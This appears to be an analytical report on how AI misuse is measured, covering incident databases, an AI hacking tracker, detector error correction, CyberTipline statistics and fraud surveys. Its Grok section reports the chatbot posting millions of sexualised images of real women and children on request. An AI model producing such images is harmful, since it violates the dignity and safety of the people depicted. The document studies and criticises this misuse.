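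The OECD's monitoring software supplied 1,143 (86%) of the 1,331 incidents involving children that Jiao and colleagues examined. AIAAIC supplied 141 and the AI Incident Database 47. The largest group of harms to individual children concerned dignity and how the child was depicted, with 475 incidents, including 316 of sexualisation and 131 of sexual exploitation. By comparison, compulsive use accounted for only 79 incidents. Jiao and colleagues decline to conclude that sexualisation is the more common harm, because dependence on a chatbot seldom produces an event that anyone can report.

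Jiao and colleagues list malicious use as the main cause in 228 incidents, or 17%, far below the 40% that Li and colleagues found. Li and colleagues recorded every cause that applied, while Jiao and colleagues chose one per incident, so the lower share doesn't show that misuse matters less in incidents involving children. Of the 447 incidents of sexualisation or sexual exploitation, only 100 have malicious use as the main cause. Another 138 fall under "contextual norms violation", a category for systems that behave or are used in ways unsuited to their setting. Some of these would surely count as misuse under Marchal and colleagues' definition.

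Even trained coders disagree about such choices. Jiao and colleagues had two people independently code 150 randomly chosen incidents and measured their agreement on a scale where 1 is perfect and 0 is no better than chance. The score for causes was 0.67, below the usual threshold of 0.80 for firm conclusions. Separating malicious from merely improper use was among the hardest judgments. The share of incidents classified as "misuse" in a database therefore depends on the coders' judgment as well as on what journalists covered.

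The OECD's *Trends in AI incidents and hazards reported by the media* analyses the monitor's stories over time. It sorts them into 14 themes, including synthetic media, child safety, cyberattacks and privacy, and finds that some take up a growing share of coverage, some come and go, and others decline. A theme's share can decline even if the number of stories about it does not. If a newspaper runs 100 stories a year on privacy while its stories on deepfakes grow from 100 to 300, privacy's share of the two falls from half to a quarter. The analysis is a good guide to what interested the press, but it can't show whether surveillance, for example, is becoming rarer.

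### Hacking, and who publishes about it

General news coverage is a poor source on AI use in cyberattacks, because the evidence for it is usually technical. *AI Hacking Incidents* (2026), an online tracker, uses reports by AI providers, security firms and governments as well as the press. By 17 November 2026 it listed 289 attacks in which somebody had stated or credibly suspected that the attackers used AI. Five date from 2023, 27 from 2024, 80 from 2025 and 177 from 2026.

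Each attack has a grade for the strength of the evidence:

| Grade | Attacks | What it requires |
|---|---|---|
| Confirmed | 146 | The provider, the victim, a government or the main investigator states that the attackers used AI, and has evidence such as usage data, recovered prompts or malware that calls a language model |
| Strong | 110 | A credible security firm or agency infers the use of AI from traces, such as the look of the code |
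| Suspected | 33 | AI use is plausible, but the evidence is thin, second-hand or the attacker's own claim |

The grades reflect how well AI's involvement is documented, so a minor attempt can be graded higher than a disaster. They also depend on who holds the records. A provider can confirm a case from its own logs, but there are no such logs for an open-weight model. Unless investigators recover the prompts or find signs of AI use in the malware itself, the case may never be graded above "strong". If hackers moved from commercial chatbots to open-weight models, the number of confirmed cases could fall while attacks continued as before.

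Of the 289 attacks, 201 (70%) also have only one independent publisher, 57 have two or more, and the remaining 31 are known only through an incident database. If a large provider or security firm stopped publishing its findings, many future attacks of the kind it now reports would go unlisted, and no second source would reveal the gap.

*AI Hacking Incidents* dates 11 attacks to the period that Marchal and colleagues studied. Six are frauds or attempted frauds with a faked face or voice, which Marchal and colleagues would have classed as scams. The other five, all from February 2024, involve state-linked hacking groups that used ChatGPT. Microsoft and OpenAI exposed these groups in a single announcement, and the tracker has no earlier case of hackers using a chatbot. The tiny share of cyberattacks in the 2024 study may therefore reflect when providers began to publish as much as what hackers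 were doing.

The tracker recorded that announcement as five entries, while the OECD's monitor recorded Anthropic's 832 banned accounts as one. Counting entries from both would give the smaller disclosure five times the weight of the larger one.

A good part of the rise from 80 attacks in 2025 to 177 in 2026 is probably genuine, although the tracker can't show how much. Some of it may come from more companies looking for attacks and publishing what they find. But the kind of attack has changed as well. AI reportedly carried out part of the attack itself in none of the 27 attacks from 2024, 13 of the 80 from 2025, and 79 of the 177 from 2026. Publishers may prefer to write up the most striking cases, which would exaggerate this change. Still, AI agents became far more capable over those two years, and it would be odd if hackers had not taken advantage of that.

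### Database shares and expert rankings

The MIT AI Risk Repository's *AI Incident Tracker* uses a language model to sort everything in the AI Incident Database into a standard list of risks, so someone deciding which risks deserve attention can easily start with the largest categories. According to the repository, systems that generate video, voices or images account for around half of the reported incidents, and the share involving fraud, scams and targeted manipulation rose every year from 2021 to 2025. In an earlier edition, most incidents with malicious actors were frauds, scams or targeted attacks, and very few were cyberattacks.

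Experts give a different answer. *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (Saeri, Graham and colleagues, 2026) reports a late 2025 survey of 272 specialists about 24 risks from the same MIT list. The survey used the Delphi method, in which participants rate the risks over several rounds and can revise their ratings after learning what the rest of the group thinks. MIT Sloan gives the top five as dangerous AI capabilities, AI-enabled weapons and cyberattacks, competitive dynamics, the centralisation of power, and sophisticated false information.

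Of the experts' top five risks, the databases record only false information in large numbers. Competitive dynamics and the centralisation of power belong to the list's socioeconomic and environmental group, for which the tracker's earlier edition recorded no more than three incidents in any year. Dangerous capabilities belong to the group on AI system failures, where the overwhelming majority of incidents involved systems that were not capable enough. Fraud, whose share of incidents has risen steadily, is not among the experts' top five.

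Much of this disagreement arises because the database counts incidents the press has already reported, including many small harms, while the experts judged how severe the harm could become over the next five years. *Prioritizing Risks from AI*, a post announcing the results, explains that the experts gave 18 of the 24 risks a more than 10% chance of a catastrophic outcome in that time if business continued as usual. A catastrophic outcome meant over a million deaths, more than $100 billion in losses, or intangible damage on a similar scale. A fraud category can grow every year without coming near that threshold. An editor also couldn't easily record "competitive dynamics" as an incident, since a race between companies has no date and no identifiable victim.

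Neither list can be used to correct the other, because the experts also read the news and their forecasts for the next five years can't be checked yet. A high rating from them isn't evidence that a harm is already happening unreported.

Cyberattacks are the exception, because they are events that a database could record. The AI Incident Database's low count seems to reflect missed cases. A specialist tracker with access to technical reports lists 289, though some are deepfake frauds that would count as scams on the MIT list. The experts' concern about cyberattacks fits the specialist evidence better than it fits the general news.

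### What the databases are good for

Despite these faults, the databases can provide a lower bound. Mengesha and colleagues argue that under-reporting is so severe that even a database with some duplicates will usually stay below the true total. This is plausible for private misuse, where missing cases are likely to far outnumber duplicates. The assumption is riskier for categories that the press covers exhaustively, such as deepfakes in a national election, because duplicates and unproven allegations could push the count above the true total. A careful analyst would first merge the duplicates and keep only well-supported cases. The 146 confirmed attacks in *AI Hacking Incidents* are therefore a safer minimum than all 289.

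The databases also give early warning. One case may be enough for this, because people can start thinking about a response before they know how common a problem is. Marchal and colleagues found that people had cloned voice actors' voices and used the clones to read out the actors' home addresses. Li and colleagues had to add a new type of harm to their list after finding that magazines had closed online submissions because editors were overwhelmed by machine-written stories.

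Individual entries can also show how a harm happens, which statistics usually can't. Jiao and colleagues describe a case in Almendralejo, Spain, where pupils used a commercial "nudify" app on ordinary photographs of girls at their school and shared the results in messaging groups. The girls had never used the app, so no warning, age limit or parental control on their own accounts could have protected them. Jiao and colleagues conclude that protection has to come when the image is made, by checking whether the person depicted has consented, and their argument doesn't depend on how many such cases there have been.

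The databases occasionally record misuse that only the user saw. Three of the five latest incidents on the AI Incident Database's front page in September 2026 were of this kind, and all three involved an arrest or prosecution. Two concerned police officers, in California and Kansas, who used number-plate readers to track partners or former partners. Local news had reported the Kansas officer's arrest in October 2022, almost four years before the database entry. The third was a knife attack on three five-year-old boys in Zürich in October 2024. Prosecutors alleged in the indictment that the attacker had used ChatGPT in planning it, and the case was added to the database nearly two years after the attack.

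## Measuring deepfakes, spam and other published material directly

Researchers can measure published material, such as spam sites and political deepfakes, without waiting years for an indictment or a journalist's interest. They can draw a random sample of posts or web pages, work out what share of it AI produced, and scale up. The main advantage is that they set the capture probability themselves. If they draw 20,000 images at random from 4.6 million, every image has about a 0.4% chance of being included, whether or not it is newsworthy.

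Sampling published material avoids most of the filters between an event and a count, because nobody has to complain or hand over a record. Researchers still have to identify which items AI made, and for thousands or millions of items they usually rely on a program that makes mistakes.

### Correcting for a detector's mistakes

Two numbers describe how good a detector is. Sensitivity is the share of AI-made items that it flags, and specificity is the share of human-made items that it correctly leaves alone. The apparent share, meaning everything the detector flags, mixes correct flags with false alarms:

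apparent share = true share × sensitivity + (1 − true share) × (1 − specificity)

Rearranging gives

true share = (apparent share + specificity − 1) / (sensitivity + specificity − 1)

Suppose a detector with a sensitivity of 0.90 and a specificity of 0.95 flags 10% of web pages as AI-written. The true share is (0.10 + 0.95 − 1) / (0.90 + 0.95 − 1) = 0.05 / 0.85, or 5.9%. Out of 1,000 pages, about 59 are AI-written, and the detector catches 53 of them. It also flags 47 of the 941 human-written pages, so nearly half of its 100 flags are wrong.

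When AI-made items are rare, an error in the specificity distorts the estimate most. If the sensitivity in this example were 0.80, the estimate would rise only to 6.7%. If the specificity were 0.90, the estimate would drop to zero, because false alarms alone would explain every flag.

### AI-written web pages

In *The uneven rise of AI-generated web content*, Visokay, Pan and colleagues (2026) applied a more elaborate version of this correction to 5.1 million pages from Common Crawl, a public archive of the web. The pages came from 71 snapshots taken between January 2019 and August 2026. In the last snapshot, about 24% of pages contained text that AI had written or edited, up from almost none before 2022. The share grew by 4.6 percentage points a year between early 2023 and early 2025, and by 8.1 points a year after that.

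To measure false alarms, they ran their detectors on pages archived before 2022, when language models wrote very little of the web and almost any flag had to be a mistake. They had set their main detector to flag only 1% of the human-written text in standard test collections, but it flagged 4.5% of the old web pages written only in English and 28.5% of those that mixed English with another language. As a check, they ran a separate commercial detector on 20,100 of the old pages, and it flagged two.

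These differences can reverse a conclusion. The main detector's sensitivity for fully AI-written English was about 0.725. Suppose it flagged 30% of English-only pages and 30% of bilingual ones. With those error rates, the formula gives a true share of 37.5% for the English-only pages and 3.4% for the bilingual ones.

The weakest part of the estimate is the detector's sensitivity outside English. Visokay and colleagues put it at 0.363, using a test collection that covers only some of the languages in their sample and contains text from 2023 models. They regard this figure as a minimum. If the detector catches more than that, AI text is rarer on non-English pages than the 17% they estimate.

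The 24% counts AI-written pages of every kind, so if the estimate is right, AI-written spam makes up at most about a quarter of the pages the study covers. AI text is most common on the least-connected sites, which include those of dog walkers and hair salons, and a hairdresser who uses a chatbot to edit a price list is not misusing it. To measure AI-written spam, somebody would also have to judge what each page is for.

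The correction also can't identify which individual flags are wrong, so a detector good enough to estimate the share of AI-written text across millions of pages can still be a poor basis for accusing one person. Visokay and colleagues mention the Caine Prize for African Writing, which put its winning story under review in October 2026 after a commercial detector flagged nearly all of it. The story's author denies using AI.

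### Social-media posts and scam messages

For disinformation, the published estimates are lower and older. *Beyond speculation* (2025) ran two detectors on multilingual social-media posts that fact-checkers had examined, and concluded that language models had written or altered at least 1.7% of the 2023 posts. The detectors disagreed widely. One gave the 2023 posts an average probability of 0.05 of being machine-written, and the other gave them 0.36. Both averages had risen since 2021, from 0.04 and 0.27, so the increase is more believable than either level. Fact-checkers also choose what to examine, so even a perfect detector could not measure AI's share of all disinformation from these posts.

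AI use is even harder to measure in scam messages. *Read This Paper to Get $50 Million* (2026), a study of mobile-messaging scams based on Reddit data, found a sharp rise between 2022 and 2023 in scams that try to start a conversation, such as a text apparently sent to a wrong number. ChatGPT became widely available at about the same time. But the study could not distinguish AI-written messages from human ones, so it could not measure how much of the rise was due to AI. Better detectors may not help much, since detectors perform worst on short texts.

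### Sexualised images made with Grok

Researchers can easily tell that an image is AI-made when a chatbot's own account posts it. xAI's chatbot, Grok, has a public account on the social network X, where users can ask it to alter photographs. Researchers studying the images it posts there only have to judge what they depict.

People had been making sexual images of others with AI for years, mostly out of sight. Fontana, Rahimzadeh and Zannettou (2026), in *@Grok Put Her in a Bunny Suit*, describe how a user would find a "nudify" app or a suitable model, upload a photograph of the target, generate the image in private, and then post it somewhere else, if at all. Outsiders could count only what people chose to post, such as the 43,000 videos that Mr. Deepfakes, one of the largest forums for such material, hosted at its peak in 2023. When users asked Grok for such images on X, the request and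 the image both appeared in a public conversation, so researchers could count the images as Grok made them, along with the requests and the accounts behind them.

Conger, Freedman and Thompson (2026) reported in *Elon Musk's Grok A.I. Chatbot Made Millions of Sexualized Images* that interest in Grok's images surged on 31 December 2025, when Musk shared a Grok-made picture of himself in a bikini. Grok posted more than 4.4 million images in the nine days from then until 8 January, compared with 311,762 in the previous nine days. Users asked it to undress women and children in photographs or put them in sexual poses.

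Three groups quickly estimated how many of the images were sexualised. Conger and colleagues used two AI models to examine 525,000 images from the first week of January, and checked a selection by hand. The Center for Countering Digital Hate, a British nonprofit, took a random sample of 20,000 images from a slightly longer period. AI Forensics' *Grok Generating Flood of Sexualized Images of Women and Minors* (2026) analysed about 20,000. The table compares their results with those of the later study by Fontana and colleagues.

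| Study | Sample | What it counted | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Conger and colleagues | 525,000 images | Sexualised images of women | At least 41% |
| Center for Countering Digital Hate | 20,000 images | Sexualised images of men, women or children | 65% |
| AI Forensics | More than 20,000 images | Images of people in minimal attire | 53% |
| Fontana and colleagues, after X's restrictions | 50,041 conversations in which Grok made an image | Explicit requests to sexualise a real person that Grok fulfilled | About 3% |

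The first estimate scales up to 1.8 million images. The second scales up to about three million, from a slightly larger total of 4.6 million, according to The Decoder's *Elon Musk's AI chatbot Grok flooded X with millions of sexualized images*. The two estimates use different definitions. Conger and colleagues counted only women and aimed to be conservative, whereas the Center counted anyone in a sexual position, in revealing clothing such as swimwear, or covered in suggestive fluid. Chance can't explain the gap, because a random sample of 20,000 has a margin of error of less than one percentage point here.

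The Center's estimate for children is less precise. The Center found 101 sexualised images of children in its sample and scaled them up to more than 23,000. Sampling error gives a range of roughly 19,000 to 28,000, which does not account for mistakes in judging age.

None of the three January shares measures consent. Particle.news' *Report Says Grok Flooded X With 3 Million Sexualized Images* notes that the Center did not look at the original photographs or the prompts, or determine whether anyone had agreed. Yet the OECD incident monitor's entry, *Grok AI Generated Millions of Non-Consensual Sexualized Images, Including Minors* (2026), describes all three million as non-consensual. Many clearly were, and some women protested publicly under the images, but the sample can't show what proportion. The monitor also records the whole episode as a single incident, as it did with Anthropic's 832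 banned accounts.

Within weeks, Britain, India, Malaysia and the United States had started investigations, and in early 2026 the European Commission opened a formal case against X under the Digital Services Act, the EU's law on online platforms. Nudify apps had offered much the same thing for years, but they had never produced a public stream of images that anybody could sample to estimate how many there were. The estimate was probably not the only reason for the official response, because the images were also far easier to make than before and their targets could see them.

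For the same reason, the episode is an imperfect natural experiment. A clean one would have moved the same amount of misuse from private apps into public view, and any change in the count would have come from visibility alone. But putting the tool inside X, where it was easy to use and Musk was promoting it, must have encouraged people who would never have looked for a nudify app. The jump from 311,762 images to 4.4 million was a real increase in public output, since Grok's account was equally public in both periods. It doesn't show how many images people had been making in private, or whether some of those people switched to X.

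### After X restricted the feature

On 8 January X limited image generation through Grok's account to paying users. The following week X said it would stop the account from producing images of real people in revealing clothing. Conger and colleagues found that Grok then mostly ignored requests for bikinis but still put women in leotards and one-piece swimsuits. The restrictions did not cover Grok's own app and website, where users could still make sexual images in private.

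Fontana and colleagues studied what remained public between 19 February and 27 March. X had turned down their request for research data in late 2025, so they used ten accounts of their own to check Grok's public replies at random times of day. They collected about two million conversations, including 51,477 in which Grok had made an image, and could analyse 50,041 of those.

An AI model flagged 2,643 conversations as explicit requests to sexualise a real person that Grok had fulfilled. One of the researchers checked every flagged conversation and confirmed 1,526, or 3.05% of all the conversations studied. Excluding 57 in which users said they were the person in the picture lowers the share to 2.94%. Without the manual check, the figure would have been 5.3%. The model wrongly flagged only about 2% of the conversations that didn't qualify, but there were so many of these that they made up 42%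 of its flags.

The manual check could not find cases that the model had missed. Fontana and colleagues think there were few, because the model caught about 98% of the true cases in a test on 200 conversations. But the model had flagged half of the test conversations, compared with only 5% of the full data. A single miss among the 100 unflagged ones would be enough to produce that 98%. If the model missed one in every 100 of the 47,398 unflagged conversations in the full data, that would add about 470 cases and raise the share to around 4%. The 3% is therefore better read as a cautious estimate than a precise one.

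The difference between the Center's 65% and the later study's 3% does not measure the effect of the restrictions. The later study required an explicit request about a real person, while the Center counted any sexualised image, including swimwear. Fontana and colleagues also have no comparable data from before the restrictions, and they decline to say whether the rate rose or fell. They do not estimate how many images Grok posted in total in those weeks, which would be needed to calculate the number of sexualised images.

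Private use of Grok is an even bigger gap, because outsiders can't sample what happens in the app. Engadget's *Grok generated an estimated 3 million sexualized images* reported that the app was still producing undressed images of real people after X had restricted the public account. If everyone who lost access on X had switched to the app, the public count would have fallen just as far as if they had all stopped. Surveys can reach some of the people depicted, but only those who know that the images exist.

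### Counting deepfake attacks

Many published deepfake totals come from news reports, even though the material itself is often public. Tom's Guide's *Researchers tracked 821 deepfake attacks* describes a count by Resemble AI, which sells deepfake detection. The company found 821 attacks in 1,760 news reports from the first half of 2026, and about one in six involved sexual imagery made without consent. In January of that year, Grok posted millions of sexualised images. Both figures can be correct, because the first counts events that reached the news and the second counts images.

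The same research attributes 87% of the AI-generated files connected with the attacks to Grok. Because a single episode can produce millions of files, this doesn't show that Grok was behind 87% of the attacks. It is an even weaker measure of harm, since a scam that costs a company its savings may need only one file.

Counts also depend on what people call a deepfake. For *Generative Propaganda* (2025), Daepp, Cuevas and colleagues interviewed 72 people in Taiwan and India around the 2024 elections, including fact-checkers, officials and political consultants. Many had expected a wave of deceptive fakes of candidates but saw relatively few. In India, creators often used AI openly, for memes or to promote a candidate, partly because deception carried legal and reputational risks. Some trackers include consensual and harmless uses alongside malicious ones, so they could show a surge in "political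 deepfakes" when most of the new material was campaign advertising that the candidates had approved.

Daepp and colleagues also describe propaganda that a deepfake count would miss. Campaigns can use AI to rewrite the same message many times, so that many people seem to have written it independently. Each post may look ordinary, and the deception becomes visible only when somebody compares the posts.

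### AI-linked reports to the CyberTipline

Even a large official count can be badly misleading. American online companies must report suspected child sexual abuse material to the CyberTipline, which is run by the National Center for Missing & Exploited Children (NCMEC). According to NCMEC's *Generative AI (GAI)*, reports linked to generative AI rose from 4,700 in 2023 to 67,000 in 2024 and 1.5 million in 2025. Some accounts, including EconoTimes' *U.S. CyberTipline Logged More Than 400,000 AI-Linked Reports in 2025* (2026), put the 2025 figure at just over 400,000. The difference matches the 1.1 million reports from one company, Amazon AI Services.

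NCMEC breaks the 2025 total down as follows. Apart from the Amazon figure, the numbers are minimums.

| What the reports concerned | Reports |
|---|---|
| Submissions from Amazon AI Services | 1.1 million |
| Abuse material that other companies found in training data | 12,000 |
| Users generating or possessing AI-generated abuse material | 7,000 |
| Users trying to generate it with an uploaded file and a text prompt | 30,000 |
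| Users engaging with or altering an abuse file with AI, without a text prompt | 145,000 |
| Other uses, such as exploitation through chat | 3,000 |
| AI's role unknown | 133,000 |

The Amazon reports came from scans of training data, not from people misusing AI. Amazon says it scanned images and videos from the public web before training its models on them, and that these scans produced 1,098,047 of its reports. Its staff later reviewed the flagged files and found that 99.6% were false positives. Amazon confirmed 4,376 cases and withdrew the other 1,093,671 reports. Together with the 12,000 reports from other companies, training-data scans account for about three quarters of the 1.5 million.

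Amazon's scan for abuse material is an extreme case of the specificity problem. It covered billions of files, so the scanner wrongly flagged at most about one in a thousand. But real abuse material was so rare that false alarms outnumbered real cases by 250 to one.

Pfefferkorn, in *Letter to NCMEC about AI-CSAM Report Statistics*, traces a months-long misunderstanding of NCMEC's figures on AI-generated child sexual abuse material to a single checkbox on the reporting form, labelled "Generative AI". A company might tick it because a user had generated an abusive image, because a user had typed a request for one, or because a scan had found an old photograph in training data. In the first half of 2025 NCMEC received 485,000 reports with the box ticked, 380,000 of them from Amazon. The *New York Times* presented the total as a flood of AI-generated images, and a press release for a Senate bill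 cited the article. Amazon later said that none of its reports concerned AI-generated material. The head of the CyberTipline said Amazon's original submissions had included "very little to almost no information", according to The Star's *Amazon found ‘high volume’ of child sex abuse material* (2026).

Removing Amazon leaves about 400,000 reports, but not all of those are cases of AI-generated abuse material either. NCMEC's *2025 CyberTipline Report* says that more than 182,000 reports involved offenders who possessed, generated or tried to generate such material. That matches the sum of the three categories of user activity in the table. Of those reports, 145,000 concern people engaging with or altering an existing abuse file, and only about 7,000 are listed as just generating or possessing AI-made material. All the categories describe serious conduct, but a headline about AI-generated images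 could be based on 7,000 reports or 182,000, depending on which categories the writer includes.

Without Amazon, the published categories also add up to only about 330,000, roughly 70,000 short of the 400,000 total. EconoTimes reports that AI's role was unknown in more than 200,000 cases, whereas NCMEC's page gives 133,000. The two figures would agree if the missing 70,000 were also reports that NCMEC could not classify, but neither source confirms this.

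The count can also be too low. Between 2023 and 2025, NCMEC's staff identified more than 158,000 images and videos as AI-generated, while the companies that submitted files had marked only about 11,000 that way. So companies often fail to label AI-made images, and the checkbox also covers hundreds of thousands of reports that involve none. These errors don't necessarily cancel out, because they affect different reports.

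Comparisons over time are also unreliable. NCMEC gives no similar breakdown for the 4,700 reports of 2023, so its figures can't show how much each kind of conduct has grown. *Into the Light Index* (Stevenson, Krzeczkowska and colleagues, 2026) notes that a rise in material tagged as AI-generated may partly reflect analysts getting better at recognising it. The real increase could still be large, and NCMEC has identified more than 275 direct victims of AI-generated abuse material. But Amazon says it improved its scanner in 2026 and expects far fewer false positives, so the total number of reports could fall by a million even if no offenders stop.

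## Victim complaints and population surveys

Researchers can ask a random sample of people whether they have lost money to a scam phone call, though they can't randomly sample the calls themselves because only the scammer and the victim hear them. For targeted misuse, where the victim holds the record, such surveys are often the closest anyone can get to direct measurement.

Police statistics cover only the crimes that police learn of and record. Criminologists call the rest the *dark figure* of crime, and in the 1970s and 1980s the United States and Britain began large national surveys to estimate it. Interviewers contact a random sample of households, whether or not anyone there has called the police. The interviewers describe events in everyday words, because many victims don't think of what happened as a crime. They ask only about a recent period, because people forget small losses and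 tend to remember big ones as more recent than they were. The American survey also returns to the same households every six months, which helps interviewers avoid counting an event twice.

Interviewers then ask whether the victim told the police, and this answer connects the survey to the official count. If C people complain to an agency and a share r of all victims do so, the number of victims is roughly

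N ≈ C / r

If victims file 1,000 complaints and a survey puts the reporting rate at 10%, dividing the complaints by the rate gives an estimate of about 10,000 victims. This corrects only for victims who know what happened but don't report it. Victims who never realise that anything happened are missing from both the complaints and the survey.

### Complaints that mention AI

Americans can report online crime to the FBI's Internet Crime Complaint Center (IC3). The *2025 IC3 Annual Report* (2026) counts just over a million complaints, with losses of almost $21 billion. Investment fraud accounts for 72,984 complaints and $8.6 billion in losses, more money than any other type of crime. In a typical case, a scammer befriends the victim online, recommends a cryptocurrency platform and shows them fake profits on it. Victims discover the fraud only when they try to withdraw the money.

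Of the investment complaints, 4,356 (6%) carry the label "AI Related", with losses of $632 million. The FBI applies this label when a complaint mentions artificial intelligence. It could therefore count a complaint about a bogus "AI trading robot" even if the scammers never used AI, and it would miss a case where the victim spent months exchanging messages with a chatbot if the complaint didn't mention AI.

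The FBI says the gap between $632 million and the $8.6 billion total demonstrates that many victims don't realise how far AI may be involved. The gap alone can't show this, because it would be the same if most of the scammers had not used AI.

A comparison by age gives a better hint that AI-related complaints depend on whether victims recognize AI. About 2.7% of complaints from people aged 17 or younger mention AI, compared with 1.6% of those from people over 60, even though investment fraud, the crime with the most AI-related complaints, makes up a much larger share of the older group's complaints. Older victims may be worse at spotting AI, but young people also face different crimes, especially extortion, in which a fake image may be obvious to the person it depicts.

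The label covers 22,364 complaints across all types of crime, but the FBI breaks down only 13,496 of them by type. Some of the remaining 8,868 may also be investment frauds. These figures can't be compared with earlier years because the FBI did not record the label before 2025.

### Multiplying by twenty

The best-known reporting rate for American fraud comes from surveys sponsored by the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the US consumer-protection agency, in 2005, 2011 and 2017. In *To Whom Do Victims of Mass-Market Consumer Fraud Complain?*, Anderson (2021) found that about 45% of victims complained to somebody other than family and friends, most often the seller. Only 4.8% complained to a government agency or a Better Business Bureau, a private organisation that handles complaints about American businesses. At that rate, estimating the number of victims means multiplying the number of complaints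 by about 21, which analysts usually round to 20.

Mengesha and colleagues used this multiplier to estimate how many people fell victim to deepfake investment scams. They started with complaints about cryptocurrency investment fraud, roughly 42,000 for 2024 and 62,000 for 2025, because the FBI associates such fraud with AI-generated media. Multiplying by 20 gave them about 850,000 victims in 2024 and 1.24 million in 2025. They acknowledge that nobody can tell how many of the complaints involved a deepfake. Applying the multiplier only to complaints that mention AI gives about 90,000 victims for 2025.

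The 4.8% includes complaints to Better Business Bureaus (just over 2% of victims) and local authorities (1.5%), so it is not the rate at which people complain to the FBI. Anderson found that less than 1% of victims complained to a state or federal body. Taken literally, that implies a multiplier of more than 100 for a federal complaint centre, and over seven million victims of investment fraud in a single year.

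That figure is hard to believe, probably because the surveys covered many kinds of fraud in which people lose little. Fewer than 1% of people who bought a fraudulent weight-loss product complained to an official body or a Better Business Bureau, compared with around 20% of debt-relief fraud victims. The average loss in the FBI's investment complaints is about $118,000, and people who lose that much are presumably much more likely to report it than people who lose $40 on diet pills.

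A more recent survey, Gallup's *United States of Scams* (2026), supports this. Gallup questioned 5,173 American adults about scams in 2025, with funding from banks, technology companies and other businesses. Victims had reported 13% of the scams to the FTC or federal law enforcement. The rate was 3% for losses under $125 and 20% for losses of $2,000 or more. The table applies several possible reporting rates to the FBI's complaints.

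| Reporting rate | Multiplier | Victims, from all 72,984 investment complaints | Victims, from the 4,356 that mention AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4.8%, any government agency or a Better Business Bureau (Anderson) | 21 | 1.5 million | 91,000 |
| 7%, federal law enforcement (Gallup) | 14 | 1.0 million | 62,000 |
| 13%, the FTC or federal law enforcement (Gallup) | 8 | 560,000 | 34,000 |
| 20%, the same, for losses of $2,000 or more (Gallup) | 5 | 365,000 | 22,000 |

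So the number of Americans who lost money to AI-assisted investment fraud in 2025 could be 22,000 or 1.5 million, depending on the reporting rate and how many of the scammers used AI. Neither figure is a firm limit. The 20% reporting rate includes reports to the FTC, so the rate for the FBI alone should be lower. But it also covers losses of only a few thousand dollars, and people who lose $100,000 may report more often.

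The reporting rate also varies between surveys. In another 2026 poll, described by the security industry association ASIS International, 15% of scam victims had gone to federal law enforcement, about twice Gallup's 7%.

Estimates of money lost vary just as much. Consumer Federation of America's *Americans Lost an Estimated $148 Billion to Online Scams & Crimes* (2026) puts true losses at about seven times the amount reported to the FBI, which gives $6.3 billion for AI-enabled fraud. A multiplier of 20 would have given almost $18 billion. ConsumerAffairs' *Older Americans lost $2.4 billion to scams in 2024, FTC says* reports that the FTC's estimate of actual losses among people over 60 that year ranges from $10.1 billion to $81.5 billion, depending on the method. The multiplier for money lost should be smaller than the multiplier for the number of victims, because victims report large losses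 more often than small ones.

### Gallup's survey of scam victims

Gallup's survey allows a direct estimate of the number of victims, without the multiplier. About 6% of the adults surveyed said a scammer had tricked them out of money in 2025, which scales up to 15.1 million people. Gallup also asked about scams on other members of the household, and collected details of 472 cases in all. Respondents said 12% of these involved AI or a deepfake.

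Applying the 12% to the 15.1 million gives about 1.8 million victims of AI-assisted scams of all kinds. The 12% represents fewer than 60 cases. Gallup's margin of error for this group is 5.2 percentage points, so with sampling error alone, the estimate could range from about 1.0 to 2.6 million.

A larger uncertainty comes from asking victims to identify AI. Gallup warns that they may find this difficult, and nobody seems to have measured how accurately scam victims do it, so the 12% is the share of victims who believed AI was involved. Victims can miss AI or suspect it wrongly, so the correction used for AI-text detectors applies here too. Two invented sets of accuracy figures show how much the result could change. If victims recognise AI in half of the scams that use it and wrongly suspect it in 5% of the others, the true share is (0.12 − 0.05) / (0.50 − 0.05), or about 16%. If they recognise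 it in only a fifth of cases and wrongly suspect it in 2%, the true share is 0.10 / 0.18, or about 56%.

Gallup doesn't report how many scams involved both AI and an investment. Respondents said 19% of scams included an investment opportunity, so the overlap could be anywhere from zero to the full 12%. Narrowing this down would require a bigger survey, because if 91,000 adults lost money to AI-assisted investment fraud, a sample of 5,173 would include about two of them on average.

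Large, rare losses also make the dollar estimate imprecise. The median loss in Gallup's survey was $500, but the average was thousands of dollars because a few people lost tens of thousands. Gallup estimates total losses of $68 billion, with a 95% confidence interval from $33 billion to $114 billion, and surveying a handful of different people could have changed that estimate by billions.

The wording of a question can affect the results even more than the sample does. Gallup counted people only if they had lost money through deception, and left out ordinary identity theft and card fraud. The Aspen Institute's *A Pervasive Threat* (2025) reports that 33% of American adults, or over 87.5 million people, said they had experienced a scam in the previous year, nearly six times Gallup's number of victims. Because the two surveys measured different things, the gap between them is not evidence that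 scams fell sharply between 2024 and 2025.

Gallup also questioned people only once, in January and February 2026, about all of 2025. Unlike the American crime survey, it had no earlier interview to help catch scams from 2024 that people misremembered as happening in 2025, so it may have counted some scams that it shouldn't have. It may also have missed others, because it collected details only of the most expensive scam in each household and did not count scams on children or those that respondents preferred not to mention.

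The survey is most useful for showing where the records are. In 55% of cases the victim told a bank or other financial institution, in 25% a payment app, and in 18% state or local police. Among respondents who said the victim had not reported the scam, 58% said one reason was uncertainty about where to report it. Bank records are therefore a better starting point than FBI records for counting voice-clone fraud, although a bank may have no reason to ask a customer whether the voice on the phone was real.

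### A trend that nobody can classify

Complaints about investment fraud rose about 52%, from 47,919 in 2024 to 72,984 in 2025. Mengesha and colleagues think harm from deepfake investment scams probably rose as well, but they label the trend "unclassifiable".

To tell whether the scams are becoming more harmful per attempt, researchers would have to divide the number of victims by the number of deepfake investment offers that reach Americans, including those that people delete. Nobody counts these offers. If victims increased by half while attempts quadrupled, the chance that any one attempt succeeds fell by more than 60%, which would suggest that people are learning to recognise the scams. If attempts instead rose by only a fifth, that chance rose by a quarter, which would suggest that the scams are becoming more convincing.

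Mengesha and colleagues found figures from security companies, including a fourfold rise in deepfakes detected worldwide between 2023 and 2024 and a 1,300% rise in deepfake fraud attempts against call centres between 2024 and 2025. But these figures cover different places, years and kinds of attack. The researchers also considered using the number of American adults on the internet, about 249 million, as the exposure. That number has hardly changed since 2023, so it can't reflect a rise in attempts. Their best guess is that attempts are growing faster than losses, but they don't trust it enough to give a classification.

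Using the same multiplier of 20 for both years does not help establish the trend, because the true reporting rate may have changed between them. Even a new website can change that rate. When the FTC redesigned its online complaint form, completed complaints rose by 28% in the following month, although no more people were visiting the site.

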